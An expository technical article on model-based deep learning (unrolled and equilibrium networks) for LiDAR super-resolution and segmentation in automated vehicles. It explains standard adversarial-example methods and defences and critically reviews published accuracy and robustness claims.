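# Model-based deep learning for explainable and robust perception in safety-critical vehicles

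## Vehicle perception, adversarial inputs and the idea of model-based deep learning

Model-based deep learning means designing a learned system around an explicit mathematical model of its task, so that training determines only the parts the model leaves unspecified. It developed in signal processing, where engineers often know a good deal about how a sensor turns a scene into measurements and would rather build that knowledge into a network than use training data to teach it. Some researchers now apply it to the perception systems of automated vehicles, hoping for networks whose workings an engineer can explain and that keep working when somebody tampers with their input.

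### What a perception system does

Perception software turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings that a vehicle can act on. Gupta and Passerone (2026) describe the steps in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*. Software filters, synchronises, calibrates and often merges the raw data from cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and LiDAR (laser ranging). Learned models, with some hand-written rules, then find and track objects, and the results go to the software that plans and controls the driving.

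Two tasks, object detection and semantic segmentation, recur in the research. Object detection draws a box around each car, cyclist or pedestrian and labels what is in it. Semantic segmentation assigns a class such as road, building or person to every pixel of an image or every point of a laser scan.

Perception mistakes are dangerous because a planner can brake only for pedestrians that the perception software has reported. Gupta and Passerone cite a fatal crash in Florida of a Tesla running on Autopilot, and a self-driving Uber car's collision with a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Neither crash involved an attacker. Such ordinary failures are hard to rule out in advance. *Towards Trustworthy and Explainable AI for Perception Models* observes that deep networks dominate driving perception and that their opacity complicates safety assurance and debugging.

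A LiDAR sensor fires laser pulses and calculates distances from the time their echoes take to return. A typical automotive unit spins a vertical stack of 16 to 128 beams through a full circle and produces a point cloud, an unordered list of points in space. Image networks need a regular grid, so many systems convert the cloud into a range image. *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Learning-Based LiDAR Super-Resolution for Autonomous Driving* (Goo, Zeng and Boehm, 2026) describes this conversion. The horizontal angle of a point $(X, Y, Z)$ determines its column, usually one of 1,024 or 2,048. The vertical angle determines its row, with one row per laser channel. The pixel value is the distance from the sensor, $r = \sqrt{X^2 + Y^2 + Z^2}$. Reversing the calculation recovers a point cloud with some loss, because rounding to the grid blurs object edges and several echoes along one beam fall in the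 same pixel.

The usual score for segmentation is intersection over union (IoU), which compares the region a network predicted for a class with the true region:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|\text{predicted} \cap \text{true}|}{|\text{predicted} \cup \text{true}|}$$

Suppose 100 points in a scan belong to pedestrians. A network finds 80 of them and also labels 20 points of road as pedestrian. The overlap is 80 points and the union is 120, so the IoU is 0.67. Researchers usually average IoU over classes, and the average can be well below 1 even on ordinary data. *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) presents a defense for a segmentation network that scores 0.647 on one standard driving dataset and 0.527 on another before any attack.

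### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered, often slightly, so as to make a perception system err. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the definition that most later work uses. Let $x$ be the input, $y$ the correct answer, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets worse. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

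$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. Most often $\mathcal{S}$ contains every $\delta$ that moves no single pixel by more than a small amount $\epsilon$. The choice of $\mathcal{S}$ carries a lot of weight, because a defence that holds within it promises nothing about a change outside it. A sticker on a stop sign, for instance, alters a few pixels enormously and leaves the rest alone.

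The quickest way to attack the problem is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. An attacker computes the gradient with respect to the input instead, which shows for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss, and then moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \, \text{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

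Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, along with an argument for why such a small change has such a large effect. In a single linear unit with weights $w$, a perturbation $\eta$ shifts the output by $w^\top \eta$, and choosing $\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sgn}(w)$ makes every term of that sum non-negative. With $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the output moves by $\epsilon m n$. Random noise of the same amplitude mostly cancels out, and if the weights are of similar size, its typical effect is only about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$. A range image of 64 by 1,024 pixels has $n = 65{,}536$, so the chosen perturbation moves such a unit roughly 256 times as far as random noise of the same amplitude.

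Real networks are not linear, which weakens the linear explanation of why FGSM works. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network behaves linearly between an input and its FGSM counterpart. It found that the two lie in different linear regions, and that the attack direction crosses more of these regions than a random direction does. FGSM still works, but it takes one large step based on a gradient that may have changed by the end of the step.

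Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputing the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ returns the result to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. Usually, nobody can tell whether an attack has found the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjecture from this that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. They also acknowledge that isolated points with much higher loss may exist, so surviving PGD is evidence of robustness but not proof.

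### What the attacker knows and what the defender can do

Both formulas require the gradient, so the attacker needs access to the model. An attack computed with full knowledge of the model and its gradients is a white-box attack. A black-box attacker lacks that access and either probes the model's outputs or computes the perturbation on a substitute network. Perturbations often transfer between networks to some degree. In one experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial images made for one network fooled a second network, trained differently, 40.9% of the time.

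The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which the defender trains the network on adversarial inputs so that it learns to resist them. Mądry and colleagues write this as a contest between two optimisations:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner problem is to find the attack, and the outer one is ordinary training against it. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, their best network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against black-box transfer attacks. A robustness figure therefore means little unless the reader knows what the attacker had access to. Gkillas and colleagues argue that adversarial training generalises poorly to attacks absent from the training set and requires the operator to retrain the perception network.

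Purification leaves the perception network unchanged and adds a separate module that cleans each input before the network processes it. Earlier purifiers mostly relied on large generative models, which learn to produce realistic data and can redraw a tampered scan as a plausible clean one. According to Gkillas and colleagues, such models for LiDAR are often far more complex than the segmentation networks they protect, which makes them awkward to run on a car's computer. This is why a small purifier designed around a mathematical model is appealing.

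A purifier complicates the question of what "white-box" means. Call the perception network $f$ and the purifier $g$. A tester can compute a perturbation with full access to $f$, maximising $L(f(x+\delta), y)$, and afterwards check whether $f(g(x+\delta))$ recovers. The attack deserves the name white-box as far as $f$ is concerned, yet it takes no account of $g$ at all. An adaptive attack targets the whole defended system:

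$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; L\big(f(g(x + \delta)), y\big)$$

The adaptive test simulates a capable attacker who knows about the defence. A purifier may remove perturbations aimed at $f$ alone but let through others designed to survive purification, and only the adaptive test can reveal this weakness.

### Noise, unfamiliar data and attacks

The word "robust" covers at least three properties, and evidence for one of them is weak evidence for the others.

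Robustness to noise concerns random disturbance, such as a flickering pixel or a slightly wrong distance reading, and is judged by how the system does on average. Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether it helps against an attacker, using MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their undefended network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. They trained one network on images with every pixel randomly shifted up or down by $\epsilon$, and another on images with uniform noise of up to that size. These networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM images, so training with noise gave essentially no protection. Adversarial training of a larger version of the network reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

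Unfamiliar data are inputs that differ systematically from the training set, although nobody intends harm. Snow or a new city can produce them, as can replacing a 64-beam LiDAR with a cheaper 16-beam one. Goo and colleagues note that 3D object detectors degrade significantly when the sensor's resolution changes, whereas image models usually handle lower-resolution pictures reasonably well.

Robustness to adversarial inputs depends on the worst case within $\mathcal{S}$. Researchers have also produced such worst cases physically, using printed patches, projected light and 3D-printed objects. An input is adversarial, whether digital or physical, if someone searched for it because it makes the system fail.

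### Between a classical algorithm and a neural network

Before deep learning, an engineer who wanted to recover a clean scene $s$ from a measurement $x$ would begin by writing down how the sensor works, for example

$$x = Hs + w$$

where $w$ is noise and $H$ describes what the sensor does to the scene. For a cheap LiDAR, $H$ might simply delete the rows that a more expensive unit would have recorded. The engineer would then look for the scene that minimises

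$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Hs\|^2 + \lambda\,\varphi(s)$$

The first term keeps the estimate close to what the sensor measured. The second penalises scenes that do not look like real ones, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. An iterative algorithm starts from a rough guess and improves it until it stops changing. Every quantity in such a method has a meaning. However, nobody can write down a very good $\varphi$ for street scenes, the sensor model is never quite right, and hundreds of iterations take time.

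A purely data-driven network, by contrast, has a generic structure and learns the whole mapping from examples. It needs no formula for what a street looks like, but it needs a great deal of data, and its many weights have no individual meaning that an engineer could check.

Shlezinger, Eldar and Boyd (2022), in *Model-Based Deep Learning*, treat these as the two ends of a continuous scale. Moving along it from the classical end, a method becomes less specific to its task and acquires more learned parameters. They sort what lies between into three strategies:

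- **Learned optimisation** keeps the classical solver as it is and lets training set the few numbers, such as step sizes, that an engineer would otherwise tune by hand.
- **Deep unfolding** cuts the solver off after a fixed number of iterations and treats each iteration as a layer with learned parameters. The result is an unrolled network, also called an unfolded network.
- **DNN-aided optimisation** leaves a classical algorithm in charge and gives one of its calculations to a deep neural network (DNN). The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects, weighs each new measurement by a factor that depends on noise statistics engineers rarely know, and a small network can supply that factor. In so-called plug-and-play methods, a ready-trained denoising network stands in for the step that involves $\varphi$.

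This grouping is a convenience, and its inventors have changed it. An earlier article of the same title by Shlezinger, Whang and colleagues (2020) had two groups, networks whose design follows an algorithm and algorithms that contain networks. A later monograph by Shlezinger and Eldar (2023), also with this title, keeps three. Many designs also combine strategies. In the LiDAR work that Goo and colleagues survey, the typical model-based network is unrolled, and each layer pairs a data-consistency step, derived from the sensor model, with a learned denoiser. It therefore belongs to the second strategy but borrows from the third.

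Deep equilibrium models are a further family, which Shlezinger and Eldar do not list among their strategies. The idea comes from *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019), and Gilton, Ongie and Willett (2021), in *Deep Equilibrium Architectures for Inverse Problems in Imaging*, brought it to image reconstruction. Their starting point was a nuisance with unrolled networks. Memory limits keep these to perhaps five or ten iterations, and a network trained for ten gives worse pictures, sometimes much worse, if one lets it run for more. An equilibrium model applies the same learned step $f_\theta$ over and over and defines its output as the point at which the step no longer changes anything:

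$$s^\star = f_\theta(s^\star; x)$$

A deep equilibrium model behaves like a network of unlimited depth. Training needs only the final point, not the steps leading to it, so memory use stays constant, and the user can choose at run time how long to iterate. However, a fixed point has to exist and the iterations have to reach it. *i-DEQ*, a 2026 paper on image restoration, still describes such models as hard to deploy, partly because finding the equilibrium takes many iterations.

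Gilton and colleagues build $f_\theta$ from the sensor model and a classical solver, which makes their equilibrium models model-based. The original equilibrium models were not, because they repeated a generic network layer. The distinction matters when someone cites results for the whole family, such as the competitive scores on Cityscapes, a street-scene segmentation benchmark, that *Recovering Pulse Waves from Video Using Deep Unrolling and Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) mentions.

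### From a faster algorithm to two larger claims

Gregor and LeCun (2010) designed the first unrolled network, in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, for speed rather than explanation or security. Sparse coding describes an image patch as a combination of a few elements from a large dictionary, and the standard solver, the iterative shrinkage and thresholding algorithm (ISTA), was too slow for real-time recognition. Their network, learned ISTA (LISTA), kept the algorithm's structure but ran only a few steps and learned the matrices used in them. Monga, Li and Eldar (2019) report in *Algorithm Unrolling* that LISTA reached a given accuracy around 20 times faster than an accelerated version of ISTA.

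In their 2010 paper, Gregor and LeCun explain that a learned solver can beat the original because it has to work only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training samples. Adversarial inputs are more or less designed to fall outside that distribution. Gregor and LeCun also count it as an advantage that gradients pass through the whole network, since this lets engineers train it as part of a larger system. But the same property lets an attacker compute an adaptive attack by passing gradients through an unrolled purifier.

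The survey by Monga and colleagues brought the case for explainability to prominence. They argue that an engineer can read a trained unrolled network as an algorithm with optimised parameters, and they name autonomous driving among the fields where one needs to know how a system might fail. Shlezinger and colleagues made a similar case in 2022, arguing that the layers pass along a gradually refined estimate of the answer, whereas the internal features of a conventional network rarely have an identifiable meaning. Eldar co-wrote all of these surveys from 2019 to 2023, so their agreement should count as the view of one school, not as several independent findings. Attention to adversarial robustness came later still. *Deep Unfolding* (Shlezinger, Segarra and colleagues, 2025) lists a connection to adversarial sensitivity among the properties that recent research has begun to uncover.

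Research on vehicle perception now claims explainability and robustness together. Gkillas and colleagues call their LiDAR purifier explainable, because each layer corresponds to a step of an optimisation, and report strong resilience to attack. A network that people can understand may still be easy to fool, though it is easy to assume that explainability implies robustness.

An explainable model is not necessarily robust. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model is highly transparent, with one weight per pixel, so its weights can be displayed as an image. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of FGSM images. FGSM is exact for this model, so anyone who knows the weights can compute the worst possible perturbation without any search. Robust models are not necessarily explainable either. Mądry and colleagues obtained their robust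 networks by training generic architectures that are not considered explainable. The two properties may still be loosely linked, since the adversarially trained weights in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment were more localised and easier to interpret.

A very small number of learned parameters is a selling point of model-based networks, but it is not by itself evidence of robustness and may even conflict with it. Mądry and colleagues found that an image classifier needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images correctly. This finding may not carry over to a purifier whose structure already encodes much of the task.

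## How an optimisation algorithm becomes a perception network

LiDAR super-resolution takes the sparse scan of a cheap sensor and estimates the dense scan that a more expensive one would have recorded from the same spot. The task attracts interest because the price difference is large. In *Guided Model-based LiDAR Super-Resolution for Resource-Efficient Automotive scene Segmentation*, Gkillas, Piperigkos and Lalos (2025) put a 64-channel unit at around $85,000 and a 16-channel unit at about $4,000. The task is also a good example of how an unrolled network is derived, because the relation between the two scans can be written in one line and a reader can check the main steps on a single pixel.

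### Splitting one problem into two

Let $X$ be the dense range image, with 64 rows and 1,024 columns, and let $Y$ be the 16-row image that the cheap sensor recorded. The sensor model is

$$Y = SX + N$$

where $N$ is noise and $S$ is a 16-by-64 matrix that picks out 16 of the 64 rows. Each row of $S$ contains a single 1 and 63 zeros. The equation puts no constraint on the other 48 rows of $X$, so endless dense scans fit any given sparse one. To choose among them, the engineer adds the penalty on unrealistic scans, $\varphi$, also called a regulariser:

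$$\min_X \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|Y - SX\|^2 + \lambda\,\varphi(X)$$

The first term alone would be an easy least-squares problem. The second is awkward, and having both act on the same $X$ makes the whole problem awkward. Half-quadratic splitting, a standard trick, gives the regulariser its own copy of the image, $Z$, and adds a charge for any disagreement between the two copies:

$$\min_{X,Z} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|Y - SX\|^2 + \lambda\,\varphi(Z) + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\|Z - X\|^2$$

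The solver now alternates. With $Z$ held fixed, only the first and last terms depend on $X$, and setting their derivative to zero gives $-S^\top(Y - SX) + \beta(X - Z) = 0$. Solving for $X$ yields the data-consistency step:

$$X = (S^\top S + \beta I)^{-1}(S^\top Y + \beta Z)$$

With $X$ held fixed, the remaining problem is to minimise $\lambda\varphi(Z) + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\|Z - X\|^2$, in other words to find a realistic image that is close to $X$. Engineers know this problem as denoising: $X$ plays the part of a noisy picture and $Z$ that of the cleaned one. For want of a good formula for $\varphi$, the designer replaces this step with a learned denoiser, a small network trained to remove noise:

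$$Z = f_\theta(X)$$

This substitution removes both $\lambda$ and $\varphi$ from the algorithm, and a trained $f_\theta$ is not guaranteed to correspond to any penalty $\varphi$. The network's structure comes from the original objective, but the trained network may not minimise that objective.

### One pixel, worked through

The matrix inverse in the data-consistency step looks expensive and is not. $S^\top S$ is a 64-by-64 matrix with ones on the diagonal for the rows that the sensor measured and zeros everywhere else. Inverting $S^\top S + \beta I$ therefore amounts to dividing each row by a number. For a pixel with measured range $y$ and denoiser proposal $z$,

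$$x = \frac{y + \beta z}{1 + \beta}$$

and for a pixel in a row that the sensor skipped,

$$x = \frac{\beta z}{\beta} = z$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, a measured range of 10 m and a denoiser proposal of 12 m, the measured pixel becomes $(10 + 6)/1.5 = 10.67$ m. If the denoiser also proposes 12 m for the unmeasured pixel just below, that pixel stays at 12 m.

An engineer can thus tell from the formula how much of each pixel comes from the sensor and how much from the network. When a 64-row image is reconstructed from 16 rows, the data-consistency step copies the network's proposal into the 49,152 of 65,536 pixels that the sensor did not measure. In the remaining quarter, the sensor measurement has a weight of $1/(1+\beta)$, which is two thirds at $\beta = 0.5$ and 99% at $\beta = 0.01$.

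Measurements affect the skipped rows only through the denoiser. Suppose that in the next round the denoiser uses the corrected 10.67 m and the values around it to propose 10.9 m for the measured pixel and 11.2 m for the one below. The data step changes the first to $(10 + 5.45)/1.5 = 10.3$ m and leaves the second unchanged. A convolutional layer with 3-by-3 filters carries information one row up or down, so four such layers carry it four rows. When the sensor records every fourth row, this is enough for each missing pixel between two recorded rows to receive information from both. This is consistent with Goo and colleagues' finding that denoisers of four or five layers suffice because the update already enforces the sensor model.

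The data-consistency step applies the same arithmetic to a false measurement, pulling the estimate towards whatever range the sensor reported. At $\beta = 0.5$, an attacker who shifts a measured range by 30 cm shifts the updated pixel by 20 cm before the denoiser has a chance to correct it.

Published designs do not always keep the boundary this clean. Xi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *FOTV-HQS*, penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, so their copy $Z$ stands for $D^\alpha X$, a filtered version of the image. Their data-consistency step becomes

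$$X = (S^\top S + \beta D^{\alpha\top} D^\alpha)^{-1}(S^\top Y + \beta D^{\alpha\top} Z)$$

Because $D^\alpha$ links neighbouring pixels, a skipped pixel depends on nearby measurements inside the data step as well, and no row is determined by the denoiser alone. The order of the steps also matters. Xi and colleagues finish with a data-consistency step, whereas the guided network of Gkillas, Piperigkos and Lalos finishes with a learned step, which can still change a measured range after the last data-consistency step has moved it towards the sensor's reading.

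### From iterations to layers

To unroll this solver, the designer stops it after $K$ rounds, each of which becomes one layer. Xi and colleagues use six rounds and start the first from an ordinary upsampled copy of $Y$. The network then trains like any other. It receives the sparse scan, a loss function compares its output with the true dense scan, and backpropagation through all $K$ rounds adjusts the denoiser's weights.

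Shlezinger and colleagues point out that settings such as step sizes often have no effect on a solver's final answer if it runs to convergence, but do affect it if the solver stops after $K$ rounds. Training can therefore tune these settings for that stopping point. Stopping early does not necessarily make the result worse, because the objective is only a proxy for what the engineer wants.

People still choose the range-image format, the matrix $S$, the solver, $K$ and the denoiser's architecture. Shlezinger and colleagues count the choice of solver as an architectural decision because different algorithms for the same problem unroll into different networks. Training mostly determines the denoiser's weights. Xi and colleagues also learn $\beta$ and the order $\alpha$ of their difference filter, but they found the results sensitive to the starting values, so these still needed tuning. When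 they varied the initial $\beta$ between 0.0001 and 1, the error was lowest at 0.1, although their published algorithm starts from 0.009.

A fixed $K$ makes the amount of computation predictable, which is useful in a car. *Comprehensive Review of Deep Unfolding Techniques for Next-Generation Wireless Communication Systems* (2025) says designers adjust the number of layers to balance performance against computation. Each round applies the denoiser again, so more rounds also let information travel further across the image.

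Designers must also decide whether every round uses the same weights. The original LISTA network did this, but Monga and colleagues note that later designs often give each layer its own weights, which adds capacity but departs slightly from the algorithm. Separate weights tie the network to the $K$ it was trained with. *Deeply Learned Robust Matrix Completion for Large-scale Low-rank Data Recovery* (2025) avoids this limit by first training a fixed number of separate layers and then adding a repeating layer with two shared parameters, so the user can run it for as long as they like. Gilton, Ongie and Willett's experiments with over-long unrolled networks showed that running longer does not guarantee a better answer.

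Unrolled networks are known for having few parameters, almost entirely because they share weights between rounds and use a small denoiser. Xi and colleagues' denoiser has four convolutional layers of 64 filters each, or about 111,000 weights. This matches the 0.111 million parameters they report for the whole network, so the six rounds evidently share one denoiser. Six separate copies would have about 0.67 million. USRNet, an unrolled network for ordinary photographs in the same comparison, has 17 million parameters, so unrolling alone does not make a network small.

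### Accuracy on recorded scans

Most studies in this area compare their results with a purely data-driven network that Shan, Wang and colleagues (2020) presented in *Simulation-based Lidar Super-resolution for Ground Vehicles*. The team trained an encoder-decoder network, which shrinks an image to a compact code and expands it again, entirely on scans from a driving simulator. They then tested it on a public recording of 8,825 scans, taken with a 64-channel Ouster sensor during a 15-minute drive through San Francisco. With ranges scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the network's average error was 0.0214, compared with 0.0324 for linear interpolation between the known rows.

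*An Efficient Deep Unrolling Super-Resolution Network for Lidar Automotive Scenes* (Gkillas, Lalos and Ampeliotis, 2023) presented an unrolled alternative with 99.75% fewer parameters than other deep-learning methods. Later LiDAR networks build on it, including one that Xi and colleagues, a separate group, trained in simulation and tested on the same San Francisco drive. Its average error was 0.0212, against 0.0223 for Shan and colleagues' network when Xi's group retrained it. The two networks were nearly as accurate as each other, but Xi's has 0.111 million parameters instead of 31 million. USRNet had an error of 0.0379, worse than the 0.0306 of plain bilinear interpolation, so an unrolled structure doesn't guarantee accuracy either.

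The gap widened when Xi and colleagues ran an object detector on the reconstructed scans. The detector's F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, was 0.954 on scans from their network. It was 0.836 on scans from the data-driven network, lower than the 0.903 for bilinear interpolation. Low average error is evidently a poor guide to whether a detector can use the result. Their results for upscaling to 128 and 256 channels are hard to interpret because they scored the output against an interpolated scan, as no real recording existed at those resolutions.

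All of these tests on the San Francisco drive create the sparse scan by deleting rows from a dense one, because two different sensors can hardly record the same scene from the same spot at the same moment. $Y = SX$ therefore holds exactly in the test data, which favours any method that has this equation built in. A real 16-channel sensor has its own beam angles and noise. Goo and colleagues report that models trained on one manufacturer's sensors often fail on another's, and they list a fixed upscaling factor as one of the limitations of unrolled networks.

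The 2026 survey by Goo and colleagues compares the families qualitatively. It reports that unrolled networks have an interpretable architecture and about 99% fewer parameters, so a fleet of vehicles can efficiently train a shared model by exchanging only the denoiser. The drawbacks it lists are limited expressiveness and possibly slower inference. It rates transformers and the related Mamba models, both purely data-driven, as the most accurate. The survey draws on published results and did not test the families against one another.

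The newest data-driven methods do not necessarily fill that gap either. *Real-Time LiDAR Super-Resolution via Frequency-Aware Multi-Scale Fusion* (2025), by the same three researchers as the survey, introduced a fast transformer-based network called FLASH. The study used 20,000 frames for training and 2,000 for testing, all from KITTI, a standard driving dataset. It compared FLASH with three other methods, all data-driven, so it does not show how a current data-driven network compares with an unrolled one.

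### Super-resolution for segmentation

A scan can look good on average and still lose the cyclists, because a cyclist covers few pixels and contributes little to the average error. Gkillas, Piperigkos and Lalos tackled this by training an unrolled network together with the segmentation network that uses its output. They add a second regulariser, and with it a second copy of the image, $V$. The data-consistency step becomes

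$$X = (S^\top S + 2\beta I)^{-1}\big(S^\top Y + \beta(Z + V)\big)$$

A skipped pixel now takes the average of the two proposals, and at $\beta = 0.5$ the sensor's weight on a measured pixel falls from two thirds to a half. (The paper's algorithm summary prints $\beta$ where the derivation has $2\beta$, which would place every skipped pixel at the sum of the two proposals, about twice the right distance.) To obtain $V$, the network multiplies $Z$ pixel by pixel with a learned mask. The true segmentation labels are used to train the mask to emphasise rare classes, and a weighted loss emphasises those classes in the reconstruction.

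They unrolled four rounds and tested on SemanticKITTI, a set of labelled driving scans, again keeping 16 of 64 rows. They used the same segmentation network throughout, and the table gives its IoU for four of the twelve classes they list.

| Input to the segmentation network | Super-resolution parameters | Frames per second | Car | Bicycle | Person | Traffic sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 64-channel scan | none | 27 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
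| 16-channel scan | none | 29 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 16 channels, transformer | 50 million | 6 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 16 channels, guided unrolled network | 0.1 million | 23 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Averaged over the twelve classes, the guided network scores 0.62, compared with 0.67 for the original dense scan, 0.50 for the transformer and 0.47 without super-resolution. Scores for people and bicycles recover strongly. The network still falls short of the expensive sensor's dense scan for some classes. Motorcycles score 0.60 instead of 0.72, and on a second dataset, SemanticPOSS, riders score 0.16 instead of 0.24.

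It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the model-based design. The researchers trained the unrolled network jointly with the segmentation network but trained the transformer separately, so the comparison changes both the architecture and the training method. Removing only the weighted loss lowered the score for people from 0.44 to 0.36 and for bicycles from 0.37 to 0.30, which suggests that the training objective matters a lot. The researchers argue that joint training is practical only when the super-resolution network is small. That seems reasonable, but it means that the unrolled structure makes joint training easier and is not necessarily the source of the accuracy.

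### Removing spurious points: the GuardAI network

Convolution typically blurs the edges between near and far objects in range images. If one wall stands at 5 m and another behind it at 15 m, averaging three neighbouring pixels across the edge gives distances of 8.3 and 11.7 m, which are points in the empty space between the walls. Shan and colleagues removed such points by running their network 50 times with random parts switched off and deleting any pixel whose predicted distance varied by more than 3%. On the San Francisco drive, the filter deleted about 8% of the points.

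Anagnostopoulos, Gkillas and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Outlier-Aware LiDAR Super-Resolution for SLAM Applications*, moved the clean-up inside the unrolled network. Their work belongs partly to GuardAI, an EU-funded project on securing AI in vehicles, drones and 5G networks that runs from 2024 to 2027. The network has the same two-copy form as the guided one, with five rounds, but it produces the second copy with a clustering algorithm that has no learned parameters. For two neighbouring beams separated by an angle $\alpha_1$, with the farther point at distance $d_1$ and the nearer at $d_2$, the algorithm computes

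$$\alpha_2 = \arctan\left(\frac{d_2 \sin\alpha_1}{d_1 - d_2\cos\alpha_1}\right)$$

This is the angle between the farther beam and the line joining the two points. A large angle suggests one continuous surface, while a small one suggests a jump in depth. With beams half a degree apart, points at 10 m and 10.05 m give 60 degrees, while points at 10 m and 12 m give 2.5 degrees. A threshold of, say, 10 degrees would put the first pair in the same object and separate the second. A stray point between a car and the wall behind it connects to neither, so it stands out.

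The researchers tested the network as a first stage for simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), in which a vehicle works out its path by aligning successive scans. They used two sequences of about 4,000 and 8,000 scans from the San Francisco recording and measured how far the estimated path strayed from a reference.

| Input to the SLAM software | Parameters | Frames per second | Error, shorter sequence (m) | Error, longer sequence (m) |
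|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-channel scan | none | not given | 11.58 | 6,717 |
| Shan and colleagues' network | 35 million | 5 | 5.53 | 67.35 |
| Earlier unrolled network | 0.1 million | 5 | 3.78 | 31.71 |
| Transformer | 50 million | 1 | 3.58 | 28.64 |
| Unrolled network with outlier removal | 0.2 million | 400 | 2.35 | 22.64 |

An error of 6,717 m means that localisation from the raw sparse scans failed completely, so any of the networks is a large improvement. The new network has the lowest error on both sequences.

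*Enhancing Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems* (Savva, Demirel and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result for the GuardAI project as up to 58% lower pose error than transformer-based methods, with 0.2 million parameters instead of 50 million. The error and parameter figures come from different comparisons. The 58% is the improvement over Shan and colleagues' network on the shorter sequence. Compared with the 50-million-parameter transformer, the error was 34% lower on the shorter sequence and 21% lower on the longer one.

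Unrolling accounts for less of the speed advantage than it might seem. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues say the two data-driven methods are slow because of their repeated random passes. Shan and colleagues report 6 milliseconds per image for their network, presumably for a single pass, which would be more than 160 frames per second on their hardware. The earlier unrolled network ran at only 5 frames per second, with half the parameters of the new one. The new network removed separate post-processing and was implemented in C++. Its 400 frames per second were also measured on a desktop graphics card, not a car's computer.

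The experiment also doesn't show exactly how much the outlier removal helped. The error on the shorter sequence is 38% lower than with the earlier unrolled network, but the parameter count also doubled, and since the clustering has no parameters, something else in the network must have changed. The reference path comes from the same SLAM software running on the full 64-channel scans, so the test measures agreement with the expensive sensor's results and cannot detect mistakes that the software makes with both inputs. The description of the experiment mentions no separate recording for training, so it is unclear how different the test scans were from the training data.

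Savva and colleagues write that the network also suppresses spurious measurements caused by adversarial manipulation, but they report no attack on it. Their overview includes attack tests only for other components, such as a purifier for camera images, and the vehicle trials had not yet taken place. The experiments by Anagnostopoulos and colleagues, by Xi and colleagues, and on the guided network did not include an optimised attack. They measured accuracy, efficiency and the handling of accidental spurious points.

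The last of these may not carry over. The clustering step picks out points that fit badly with their neighbours, which is what blurred edges produce. An attacker could instead choose points that fit well with one another, such as the outline of a car that is not there, and these would form a normal cluster. A proper test would be an adaptive attack, which would need a way around the clustering step because its yes-or-no decisions provide no useful gradient.

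## What the claim to be explainable amounts to

Researchers who call an unrolled network explainable may have any of four properties in mind, and a network can have some of them without the others. The LiDAR super-resolution networks show what each looks like in practice:

- A stated objective. The designers wrote down what counts as a good reconstruction before they trained anything, so other people can criticise it.
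- Layers with a known function. One step pulls the scan towards the sensor's readings, and the next removes noise.
- Parameters with a meaning. $\beta$ sets how far the denoiser can override a measured range. In other networks such a parameter may be a step size, a threshold or the weight given to prior knowledge.
- Intermediate estimates that people can inspect. Every round produces a complete range image, which an engineer can plot.

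All four are useful to a design engineer. If reconstructed scans stray too far from the sensor's readings, the formula for the data-consistency step shows that $\beta$ is the parameter to adjust. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the sensor's weight on a measured pixel from 67% to 91%. If the sensor occasionally reports wildly wrong ranges, the engineer can see that squared error is a poor choice, because it penalizes a 5 m discrepancy 100 times as much as a 50 cm one. A penalty that grows more slowly would lead to a different network.

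A safety assessor has to judge how the system will behave on inputs that nobody has tried. The stated objective helps because the assessor can challenge its assumptions. For example, $Y = SX + N$ assumes that the cheap sensor's beams coincide with rows of the expensive sensor's scan, so an assessor can question whether the network suits a vehicle whose beams point elsewhere before anyone drives it. In its simple form, the data-consistency step also has a guarantee that the learned denoiser lacks. Its output for a measured pixel provably lies between the range the sensor measured and the value the denoiser proposed, whatever the input.

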